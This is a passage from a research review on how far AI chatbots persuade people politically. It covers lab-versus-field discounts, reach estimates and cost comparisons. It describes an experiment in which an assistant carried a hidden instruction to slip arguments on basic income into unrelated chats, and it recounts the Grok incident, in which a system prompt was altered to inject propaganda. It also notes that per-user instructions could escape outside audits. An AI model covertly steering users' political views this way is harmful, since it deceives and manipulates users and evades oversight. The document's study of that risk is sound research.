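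The articles had a statistically significant effect on 6 of 17 outcomes in the laboratory and 1 of 17 in the field. Approval of the governor fell by 9 percentage points in the laboratory and rose by 1 in the field, though that rise could be due to chance. Ignoring direction, the laboratory effects were about 3 points larger on average. This gap is probably somewhat too high, because only 417 people came to the laboratory while 1,135 returned the mailed questionnaire, and the noisier estimates from a smaller sample look larger when direction is ignored. Based on the published standard errors, noise alone would produce a gap of a little over 1 point.

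The comparison is more convincing for the five questions whose topics came up in all four articles. The average effect on these questions was about 8 points in the laboratory and under 1 in the field. On topics that no article mentioned, there was no effect in either setting. Jerit and colleagues suggest that a close match between message and question helps laboratory participants guess what the researchers are looking for and brings the relevant attitudes to mind just before the question. AI persuasion experiments have about the closest match possible, since participants rate a statement and then discuss the same statement.

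Delay seems to explain part of the gap. Among field participants who returned their questionnaire within the first week, three of the four significant differences between laboratory and field disappeared. Only 448 people replied that early, which makes any difference harder to detect, and they chose when to reply. But the correlation between laboratory and field effects across the 17 questions was also higher for them, at 0.43 compared with 0.21 for everyone.

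Neither study isolates S for a chatbot. The field effect in Tallahassee is an average over everyone who was sent a newspaper, and the researchers could not observe who read the articles. The drop from 8 points to under 1 therefore reflects both R and S in the working equation.

### Where laboratory and field agree

Reviews that cover more subjects are more encouraging. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, collected 12 pairs of laboratory and field studies that researchers had set out to compare. The subjects included bribery, charitable giving and competition. Across 21 effects from these pairs, effects that were larger in the laboratory tended to be larger in the field. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the effects were in exactly the same order in both settings. The correlation falls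 to 0.56 if all 17 outcomes from Tallahassee count separately instead of one. The paper also reported a correlation of 0.80 after adjusting for random error, but *Errata*, a later list of corrections, lowers this to 0.73.

Psychologists have found similar agreement in a larger set of comparisons. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?* reports that Greg Mitchell, a social psychologist, examined 217 laboratory-field comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation between laboratory and field effects was about 0.7, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. It was 0.89 for research on work and organizations but only 0.53 for social psychology, the discipline closest to political persuasion. Of all the laboratory effects, 14% changed direction in the field.

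These correlations support AI forecasts less strongly than they might seem to. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so it would be 1 even if every field effect were a tenth the size of its laboratory counterpart. Only two of Coppock and Green's 12 pairs concerned political messages. Nine of the 12 field studies measured outcomes immediately, so most of the comparisons don't include the delay that seems to have mattered in Tallahassee. Pairs that agree may also be more likely to be published. In an invented example from Coppock and Green, leaving out two of eight pairs raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.76.

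### Campaigns and canvassing

For voting, field experiments can measure the effect of persuasion directly. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The experiments tested contact such as mail, phone calls and visits from canvassers. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact did persuade people when it happened long before the election and their opinions were measured immediately, but the effect faded. It also persuaded people in a few cases where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put great effort into finding persuadable voters. Contact was also persuasive in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where party labels give voters less guidance.

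Campaign messages also have little effect in a presidential race when people are made to watch them, so voters throwing away leaflets and hanging up on callers may not fully explain the zero. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context ...* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments from the 2016 American presidential campaign, in which 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. An advertisement changed a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to a little over 1 point on a 100-point scale. It changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The effects were similar for attacks and positive messages, and for supporters of different parties.

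So at least in this kind of race, much of the difference from a typical AI persuasion experiment comes from T. The effect of roughly 1.4 scale points per AI in Lin and colleagues' Harris-Trump experiment is consistent with this. Applying a large discount for the setting to a 10-point effect on an unfamiliar policy might happen to give a realistic number for a presidential election, but for the wrong reason, and the same discount would be wrong for a ballot measure.

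Some field effects are large and last for months. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) studied deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judgment and ask people to connect an issue to their own experience. Canvassers spoke with 501 voters on their doorsteps in Miami-Dade County, Florida, who were randomly assigned to a conversation about either transgender people or an unrelated topic. About ten minutes of conversation about transgender people reduced prejudice against them by more than Americans' attitudes toward gay people improved, on average, between 1998 and 2012, and the effect was still there three months later.

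The comparison covered people who had already answered a survey and who opened the door, so a campaign would have to discount the effect to account for everyone else. The result still shows that persuasion can work in an ordinary setting. Egami and Hartman note that a larger program might struggle to recruit equally good canvassers. A company can copy a chatbot exactly, so this problem should weaken AI persuasion less as it expands, although the company may well give the public a different version from the one in the experiment.

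*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports later field experiments with 6,869 voters, in which canvassers who only made arguments had no detectable effect on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants. Otherwise identical conversations that also included an exchange of personal stories moved attitudes by 0.08 SD for at least four months. AI models in the *Science* experiments were most persuasive when told to provide facts. This difference is a reason to doubt that the best strategy in a chat window is also the best in every other setting, although the results don't directly contradict each other because the persuaders, issues and media all differ.

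### Nudges in journals and in government

People who want a general rule for how much to reduce experimental estimates sometimes take one from research on nudges, which are small changes to letters, forms or reminders that encourage a particular choice. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two large American organizations that test nudges for government agencies. The academic nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, and those in the government trials raised it by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much.

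Most of this gap comes from selective publication rather than from moving from research to real life. Academic journals tend to publish trials with large effects, and in small trials a large estimate is often partly luck. DellaVigna and Linos had the full record of the government trials, including the disappointing ones, and estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

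The main AI persuasion experiments have thousands of participants, so chance can inflate their estimates much less. Dividing those estimates by six because of the nudge results would mostly correct for a bias they don't have. Selective publication could still affect the literature as a whole, especially its smaller studies, but that would be a reason to lower T rather than S.

### Why one discount does not fit every case

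Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk, cited by Barabas and Jerit, proposed describing the exaggeration in survey experiments with an "inflation parameter". A single value for it would make forecasting much easier, but the comparisons above do not provide one. Field effects were about two thirds of survey effects for knowledge among people exposed to the news, less than a fifth for beliefs in the same group, and about a tenth for the closely matched questions in Tallahassee. These ratios are uncertain enough that some of the variation among them may be noise, but they also measure different things, and there are good reasons to expect them to differ.

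The most obvious difference is attention. Survey participants read a message because the survey requires it, while a newspaper at home may go unread. How much of the effect is lost outside the survey therefore depends on how much attention people would give the message there. A user who asks an assistant which candidate has the better housing policy will probably read the answer about as carefully as a survey participant would, but the same user may skim past a political remark in a reply about a recipe. S could therefore be fairly close to one for answers that people ask for and much smaller for arguments they didn't want.

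What people already know also affects the ratio, though it affects T as well. If the survey uses an issue that is new to participants and the forecast concerns a familiar one, the ratio will be low even if people pay full attention. Much of this difference disappears if both concern the same issue at the same time. What people know can also change between the experiment and the date of the forecast. For example, an obscure ballot measure may be familiar to most voters by the end of a campaign.

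Finally, the ratio depends on the outcome, because the effect can shrink at each step from learning a fact to changing a belief to changing a vote. To learn a fact, people only have to notice and remember it. The fact changes their beliefs only if they also accept it and decide that it matters, and it changes their vote only if it outweighs everything else they think about the candidates.

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size, because inattention and delay usually shrink effects without reversing them. The ranking of several messages is harder to preserve, but it carries over if they all lose about the same proportion of their effect. For example, if three messages move opinion by 12, 8 and 4 scale points in a survey and only a quarter of people pay attention to each outside it, the population effects are 3, 2 and 1 points, and the order stays the same.

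That condition is doubtful when the messages take different amounts of effort. In the *Science* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 scale points and a conversation with it by about 9. If 30% of a population would read the message but only 10% would have the conversation, and the effects on those people were the same as in the experiments, the message would move average opinion by 1.8 points and the conversation by 0.9. The message has the larger effect on average opinion whenever it reaches more than about one and a half times as many people.

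## A persuasive chatbot in eight weeks of ordinary use

The comparisons between surveys and ordinary life so far concern newspapers, advertisements and canvassers. Velez and colleagues made the comparison for a chatbot, using the same group of people, issue and questions in both settings.

### The assistant and the three groups

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode like those of commercial products. It ran by default on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, but users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In June and July 2026 the researchers emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences and past conversations.

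Participants then had four weeks to get used to the assistant. The researchers paid them to complete weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. On August 4, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income.
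- The control group (1,106 people) used the assistant without that instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the assistant without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, they had one conversation inside the final survey with a chatbot that argued against their position on basic income.

Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money.

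The hidden instruction was in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. It directed the assistant to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, and then to add one or two sentences against the user's existing position on basic income. The assistant was to do this "at most once per conversation, briefly, and only when it fits organically". The few neutral participants got arguments for a side chosen at random. Another model checked each mention, and the software deleted a reply's closing paragraph if the mention there seemed forced.

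The final survey asked three questions about basic income, once before and once after a built-in conversation. For the stealth and control groups, this conversation was about autumn. About 81% of each group completed the survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the results.

### How much persuasion people received

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and put suggested conversation topics about money and the economy on its home page. All three groups saw these features, so the comparison between groups remained fair. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered basic income. Without the new features, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

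Even with this help, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Some mentions were also weak. Arguments against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits, while arguments for it usually left out the drawbacks. Over the eight weeks, the average member of the stealth group had 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and 44% of the group had at least one.

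A shortage of openings is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize conversations in which the assistant could have raised basic income. It identified about 18 per participant, and the assistant raised the subject in 11% of them. The classifier may count too many conversations as openings, but a company that cared less about subtlety could probably still have reached more people without changing what they talked about.

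### What the two treatments did to opinion

Velez and colleagues compared the stealth group with the other two groups combined, using the answers given before the built-in conversation. For the overt conversation, they compared the overt group with the control group, using the answers given afterwards. All effects are in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

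| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three questions (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in steps on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The evidence that stealth persuasion had any effect is borderline. The estimate of 0.034 SD is statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers preregistered, but its interval in the table begins at almost exactly zero. Seven weekly surveys, each with one question about basic income, showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear upward trend.

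The evidence that the effect was small is much stronger. Even at the top of its interval, 0.069 SD, stealth persuasion would have moved the average answer by about 2.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, a fifth of the overt effect.

The estimate of 1 percentage point is less precise, because sorting people into supporters and everyone else discards information about how much their views changed. Its interval runs from a small backlash to a gain of nearly 4 points, which would turn 48% support for a ballot measure into a narrow majority. An experiment with this much random error would reliably detect an effect on support only if it were about 4 points or more. The results therefore rule out a stealth effect close to the size of the overt one, but not one that could decide a close vote.

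This percentage point also differs from a change in national support, because the assistant argued against whatever each person believed. Successes with supporters and with opponents counted equally, although they would cancel out in a national total. If a company pushed everyone toward one side, many users would already agree with it.

### Splitting the tenfold gap

With 51 percentage points more people reached and an effect among the reached of 0.068 SD, the gap splits into two parts:

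0.36 ÷ 0.034 ≈ (1 ÷ 0.51) × (0.36 ÷ 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.

Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two, and weaker persuasion of each person reached accounts for a factor of about five.

In this experiment, the assistant's stealth persuasion was limited more by its weaker effect on the people it reached than by its limited reach. If it had reached everyone, with the same effect on each person, the overall effect would have been about 0.07 SD. If it had still reached only half the group but moved each of them as much as the overt conversation did, the overall effect would have been about 0.18 SD. The result differs from the common-sense view that stealth persuasion fails mainly because people seldom talk about politics with an assistant. Reach could become the bigger obstacle on a topic that comes up much less often.

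The factor of five is uncertain because the interval for the effect among the people reached runs from 0.000 to 0.136 SD. Even at the top of that interval, the overt conversation would be 2.6 times as effective.

The estimate would also be wrong if the hidden instruction changed opinions outside the conversations the researchers counted as persuasive. The assistant might have slanted its answers about welfare without naming basic income, and some of the hedged mentions may have persuaded people too. The division would then attribute those effects to the people counted as reached. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) simulates this error with a treatment that only 15% of people take up but that slightly affects everyone else, and the resulting bias is larger than that slight effect. In the stealth experiment, where about half the group was reached, the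 bias would be roughly as large as the effect on the unreached.

The estimate also counts people only as reached or not reached, which hides differences in how many persuasive conversations they had. *Coarsening Bias* (Marshall, 2016) shows that treating a dose with many levels as a yes-or-no variable can inflate this kind of estimate. The people reached here had between two and three persuasive conversations on average, so 0.068 SD is better understood as the combined effect of those conversations. Correcting for both problems would make a single stealth conversation even weaker relative to an overt one, so neither undermines the conclusion that weak persuasion was the larger factor.

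### Why the arguments did so little

Both models could persuade people. Before the launch, the researchers had 1,000 people on Prolific talk with one of the two models about basic income or something unrelated. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. Both effects are larger than the 0.36 SD among the voters, another sign that Prolific participants may be easier to persuade, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

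Secrecy does not seem to have been the main problem either. During the familiarization period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Under a hidden instruction, it argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health, while it gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, about five times the later stealth effect. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions. A hidden agenda can therefore change attitudes when the conversation is about the subject of that agenda, and the comparison with a balanced account probably understates the arguments' potential effect.

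A passing mention is a much smaller treatment than a whole conversation. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. The true difference is probably greater, because many sentences in a conversation devoted to basic income argue about it without naming it. Length alone may not explain the factor of five, though. Two or three stealth mentions add up to about 150 words, so if people responded only to the number of words, the participants who were reached should have changed their views more than they did. In the overt conversation, participants also had to think about the policy and could raise objections, which the chatbot then answered. In a stealth conversation, a user who wanted help with a budget could skip the two sentences on basic income.

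Some of the effect may also have faded before it was measured. The overt group answered the questions straight after the conversation, while the stealth group sometimes answered weeks after a mention. Among the 24% of respondents who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. With a seven-day window, it was 0.087 SD. If these estimates are taken at face value, fading explains a factor of about two in the difference between the groups, leaving a factor of about two and a half to be explained by the brevity and setting of the mentions. But people who discussed money just before the survey may differ from everyone else, and Velez and colleagues warn against treating these estimates as causal.

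The effect on opinion was no larger for people who were predicted to give the assistant more opportunities to persuade them. The researchers made these predictions by replaying each participant's conversations from before the experiment and estimating how often the hidden instruction would have produced an argument. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

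This result doesn't rule out the same small effect from every stealth conversation, because the extra 1.1 conversations would then move opinion by only about 0.03 SD, too little for the test to detect. It does count against each additional conversation having nearly as large an effect as an overt one.

The average also combines two directions of persuasion with different results. Opponents of basic income, who heard arguments for it, moved by 0.057 SD in the stealth group and 0.22 SD after the overt conversation. Supporters, who heard arguments against it, moved by 0.022 SD and 0.42 SD. The overt effect was therefore about four times the stealth effect for opponents and nineteen times for supporters. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, and the estimates are noisy, but it would be a mistake to treat "one tenth" as a constant for every message.

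### Force and detection

Making a weak message longer or more frequent also makes users more likely to notice it. Even with the restrained assistant, the stealth group agreed more than the control group that the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). These differences are small, about an eighth of a step on a five-point scale.

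Neither trust in the assistant nor the number of messages people sent fell. But participants had a reason to stay that ordinary customers lack, because the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week. The survey answers may be the better guide to what ordinary customers would do.

Participants rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one on how hard it tried to persuade them, about twelve times the increase for the stealth assistant. The overt chatbot's effect on opinion was about ten times as large as the stealth assistant's. So in this experiment, the stealth assistant's persuasion was less noticeable mostly because it was weaker. The comparison is rough, because people rated the overt chatbot just after one conversation and the stealth assistant after weeks of use.

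At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the instructions for the chatbot Grok on the social network X. For several hours, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about unrelated subjects. When one user asked how many times the television network HBO had changed its name, Grok answered correctly, then turned to attacks on South African farmers (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*).

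Users noticed the same day. By Thursday the replies appeared to have stopped, and someone had deleted many of the earlier ones. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor its answers around the clock, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus ... was 'unauthorized'* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* argued that the attempt was almost certain to backfire because the replies were irrelevant, and predicted that later attempts would be subtler. We do not know whether Grok changed anyone's mind, but the replies were inefficient propaganda, since some of them also noted that courts had rejected the claim.

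A subtler change is harder for individual users to see, but outsiders can still detect it. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*). By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

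Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits of this kind could expose covert persuasion, because the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. That is true when the chatbot's instruction applies to everyone. But their own instruction depended on each user's existing opinion, and an auditor asking questions from a new account could miss an instruction like that.

### What could make the effect smaller or larger elsewhere

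Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier. Economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work another 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion, so an assistant would rarely have a natural opening to discuss abortion. Only about 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, similar to the half a percent that Anthropic found for elections and voting among American conversations with Claude. Attitudes on issues like abortion are also firmer, so Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on them. Participants were also paid to use the assistant and received suggestions to talk about the economy.

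Other features of the study limited the chatbot's persuasiveness. The researchers asked for at most one brief mention per conversation and relied entirely on the system prompt. A company could also train its model to persuade, which made small open models more effective in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, or have it favor slanted sources when it searches the web. It could continue for years, with users who have relied on the assistant for much longer than four weeks. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them wary.

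If a company wanted to shift views on a divisive issue without anyone noticing, 0.034 SD would probably overestimate the effect, because the chatbot would have fewer openings to persuade and users would hold firmer opinions. If the company trained its model to persuade or controlled which sources the model cited, the experiment gives little basis for an upper limit, because the researchers tested neither. The experiment also doesn't measure how an unmodified assistant affects its users' politics, because the control group used one too.

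## How many people discuss politics with AI assistants

The researchers paid participants in the stealth experiment to use the assistant. Estimating reach (R in the working equation) for the general public requires knowing how people use assistants when nobody pays them. Pollsters and AI companies publish several figures that resemble reach, and the largest is thousands of times the smallest.

### Four figures that resemble reach

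The number of people who use AI assistants for any purpose is an upper limit on how many people the assistants could persuade. About half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them every day, according to a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The limit is lower for a single provider, even ChatGPT, which dominates the market and is used by 44% of adults, according to The Next Web's report on the same survey, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

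Only some of the people who use AI assistants ever raise politics with them. Their number depends on the period measured, since someone whose only political questions are about an upcoming ballot counts in the month before the election but not in the month after.

Companies' records usually give the share of conversations that are political, not the share of people who discuss politics. A thousand political conversations could come from a thousand people or from twenty frequent users, so estimating the share of people from the share of conversations requires further assumptions.

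Reach includes only people who had a conversation containing a persuasive message. It excludes a user who asks where to vote and gets the address of a polling station, even though that conversation is political. It includes users whose assistant was steered to put a political argument into a conversation about something else, as the stealth assistant did when users asked about money.

### What people tell pollsters

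Pew surveyed 5,273 American adults between October 12 and 18, 2026, about two weeks before the midterm elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the elections. That was 15% of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report with more of the results. Of the people using chatbots for election information, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

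Surveys with broader questions get larger numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. If only half of adults use chatbots at all, 44% of adults would be about nine in ten chatbot users. The share could be that high if people counted asking a single question about a tariff or a court ruling, but the two pollsters may also have reached different kinds of people.

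The figures for news also depend on wording. In February 2026, 13% of adults said they use chatbots for getting news (Pew Research Center, 2026). In August 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the share for 2025 is 9% or 25%, depending on whether "rarely" counts. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that the share has risen since then. In the newer survey, 57% of people who ever get news this way said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, which means many of them do not simply trust what they read.

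### What conversation records show

Surveys rely on people's memory, and Pew's October survey missed the last days of the campaign, when some voters look at their ballot for the first time. Records of conversations avoid both problems, but they count conversations instead of people.

The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 14, 2026), which analyzes 250,000 conversations from one recent week. Of American conversations on the company's consumer app, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about 25 conversations, even if all 250,000 were American.

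The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and democracy, used data released by Anthropic that covered April and May 2026. It put politics at about half a percent of American conversations, less than a tenth of the 5.75% in Anthropic's October analysis. The elections were further away in spring, but most of the difference probably comes from how conversations were counted. The released data sort conversations by their main topic, while the October analysis counted every conversation that touched on politics or social issues. A student's request for help with an essay on housing policy would probably count as political in the October analysis and as homework in the released data.

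Most of these exchanges are not much like the ones in persuasion experiments. In Free Systems' analysis, nearly half of political requests ended in an explanation, more than a fifth in an analysis or summary, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation. Since political requests make up half a percent of all conversations, that 3% is 0.015% of the total. This is close to Anthropic's figure of 0.01% for requests about whom to vote for, although the two categories differ. The most effective instruction in the *Science* experiments was to provide facts, so a slanted explanation might still persuade someone who never asked for advice.

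An approaching election raises all these shares. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary increased the political share by 0.1 percentage points, or about 20%. From this, it projected a share of about 0.7% for November. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the week Anthropic had studied earlier. These figures don't contradict the projection, which covered only conversations mainly about politics, over a period longer than one day.

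Anthropic's percentages come from a tool that uses Claude to classify users' conversations. Outside researchers who use the tool write a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researchers see only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each (Anthropic, 2026). A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

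In Pew's survey, 40% of people who used chatbots for election information had sought suggestions about how to choose. In Anthropic's records, users asked whom or what to vote for in only about one election conversation in fifty. These figures can both be right because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations, so a single request among many factual questions is enough to put a person in Pew's 40%. Asking how to choose is also a broader category than asking whom or what to vote for.

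There is much less information about ChatGPT, which matters most because it has the most users. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that people ask about registration, deadlines and results, explore ideas and test arguments, but it gives no percentages. In a reply to a reader, Free Systems noted that OpenAI and Google also have data-sharing programs, but neither includes quite the same information about politics. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, so applying Anthropic's percentages to all assistants is a guess.

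### From conversations to people

To turn a share of conversations into a share of people, suppose that each conversation has the same probability p of being about elections, independently of all others, and that each user has n conversations a month. The share of users with at least one election conversation is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.51% of conversations are about politics, as Anthropic estimates, and each user has 30 conversations a month, then about 14% of users (1 − 0.9949³⁰) would discuss politics with an assistant at least once a month. If half of adults use assistants, that is about 7% of adults.

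These results are very close to Pew's 15% of chatbot users and 8% of adults, but partly by luck. The figure of 30 conversations is an assumption, and people who told Pew in October that they were using chatbots for election information may have been thinking of a period longer than a month. Still, the comparison suggests that neither source is wildly wrong.

The weakest assumption is that conversations are independent. Someone who asked about a candidate yesterday is more likely than other users to ask about the election today, and a second conversation with the same person doesn't increase the number of people reached. The table shows what happens in the example if a fifth of users account for all conversations of a given type.

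| Type of conversation | Share of conversations | Users with at least one a month, if all users are alike | The same, if a fifth of users have all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | 83% | 20% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 14% | 11% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Clustering greatly changes the estimated number of people who discuss a common topic, but it has almost no effect for rare topics, because few people would have a second conversation about a rare topic even without clustering. In this example, a forecaster who knows the share of conversations can therefore be fairly confident about how many people get voting advice, but not about how many discuss politics in general. Free Systems acknowledged that it doesn't know how much of the political use of Claude comes from the same people returning.

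The estimate also changes quickly as an election approaches. Election-related activity rose to just over 1% of the use of Anthropic's products in the weeks before the 2024 vote, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. If every user had one conversation a day and was equally likely to discuss the election, a month at 1% would reach 26% of users. A single day at 5% would reach 5% of users, many of whom are about to vote and have little time to forget what they read or to hear the other side.

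### People who ask and people who have to listen

Multiplying reach by the average effect from a survey experiment assumes that people who start political conversations respond like everyone else. Research on television suggests they may not. The political scientist Markus Prior argued in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) that cable television let people who preferred entertainment stop watching the news, while people interested in politics watched more of it. In experiments that Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson reported in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), partisan programs had weaker effects on participants who could switch to something else than on those who had to watch. This was partly because those who switched missed the message, but people who preferred entertainment also reacted more strongly than news viewers when they had to watch.

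If chatbots work the same way, the people who are easiest to persuade are the least likely to bring up politics. The average change in a population is

R × T + Cov(r, t),

where r is 1 for each person reached and 0 for everyone else, t is the effect a conversation would have on that person, and T is the average of t over the whole population. The covariance is negative if the people reached are harder to persuade than average. Suppose a steered assistant reaches 8% of adults and a conversation would move the average adult by 5 scale points. Multiplying gives a change of 0.4 points. If the people who actually ask would move by only 2.5 points, the change is 0.2.

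The covariance could also be positive. A reader of Free Systems' analysis pointed out that voters presumably ask about things they are not yet sure of, so an answer may influence them more than it would influence someone who hadn't asked. In Verasight's survey, 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate, and those who do use one may trust it more than other adults would.

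The type of contest probably matters too. Anthropic found that most people came to Claude for information during the midterms, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Californian who turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by a race with 61 candidates. Voters in such contests have weak preferences, and experiments find larger effects when preferences are weak. Requests for advice and openness to persuasion may therefore both increase as contests become more obscure, even if the people who discuss politics with AI most are the hardest to persuade within any one contest. Using the reach and effect from a presidential race to predict a vote on judges could underestimate both.

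### The price of a conversation

A campaign that runs its own persuasive chatbot has to pay to reach voters. Chen and colleagues estimated that this costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. Both estimates start from the 5-percentage-point increase in support for an immigration policy that remained after five weeks. A persuaded voter here means one more supporter of a policy, not necessarily one more vote for a candidate.

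The researchers calculated the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of a conversation by 0.05. Conversations recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 each, or $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to take part reduced these costs to $2.64 and $53, and recruiting on Prolific reduced them to $2.39 and $48. To get the $53 figure, the researchers counted anyone who wrote even one message as having had a full conversation. If we count only people who wrote at least two, as the researchers did when they calculated how many votes the method could yield, the cost per persuaded voter is about $73.

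Campaign practitioners put the price of advertising at $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. Chen and colleagues assumed that an unskippable YouTube advertisement has 1% of the effect the video had in the survey. The cost per persuaded voter is then $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100, where the second 0.05 is the video's effect in the survey.

The result depends mostly on that 1%. The researchers had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain in real advertising. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer and made no similar reduction for the chatbot. They acknowledge both choices and present the calculation as a way to set bounds, but a reader who sees only "$48–$74 versus $100" would conclude that chatbots are cheaper.

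If an advertisement keeps a share s of its survey effect, advertising costs $1 ÷ s per persuaded voter. With the median answer of 14%, that is about $7, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost. The chatbot is cheaper only if s is below about 1.4% to 2%, depending on how the campaign recruits people, and only if the chatbot's own effect doesn't shrink outside the survey. At the prices in Google's data, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, advertising would be cheaper still. Better models don't change this comparison much. In the later benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, a conversation about the same tuition policy had about one and a half times the effect of a video, while raising s from 1% to 14% cuts the cost of advertising by a factor of 14.

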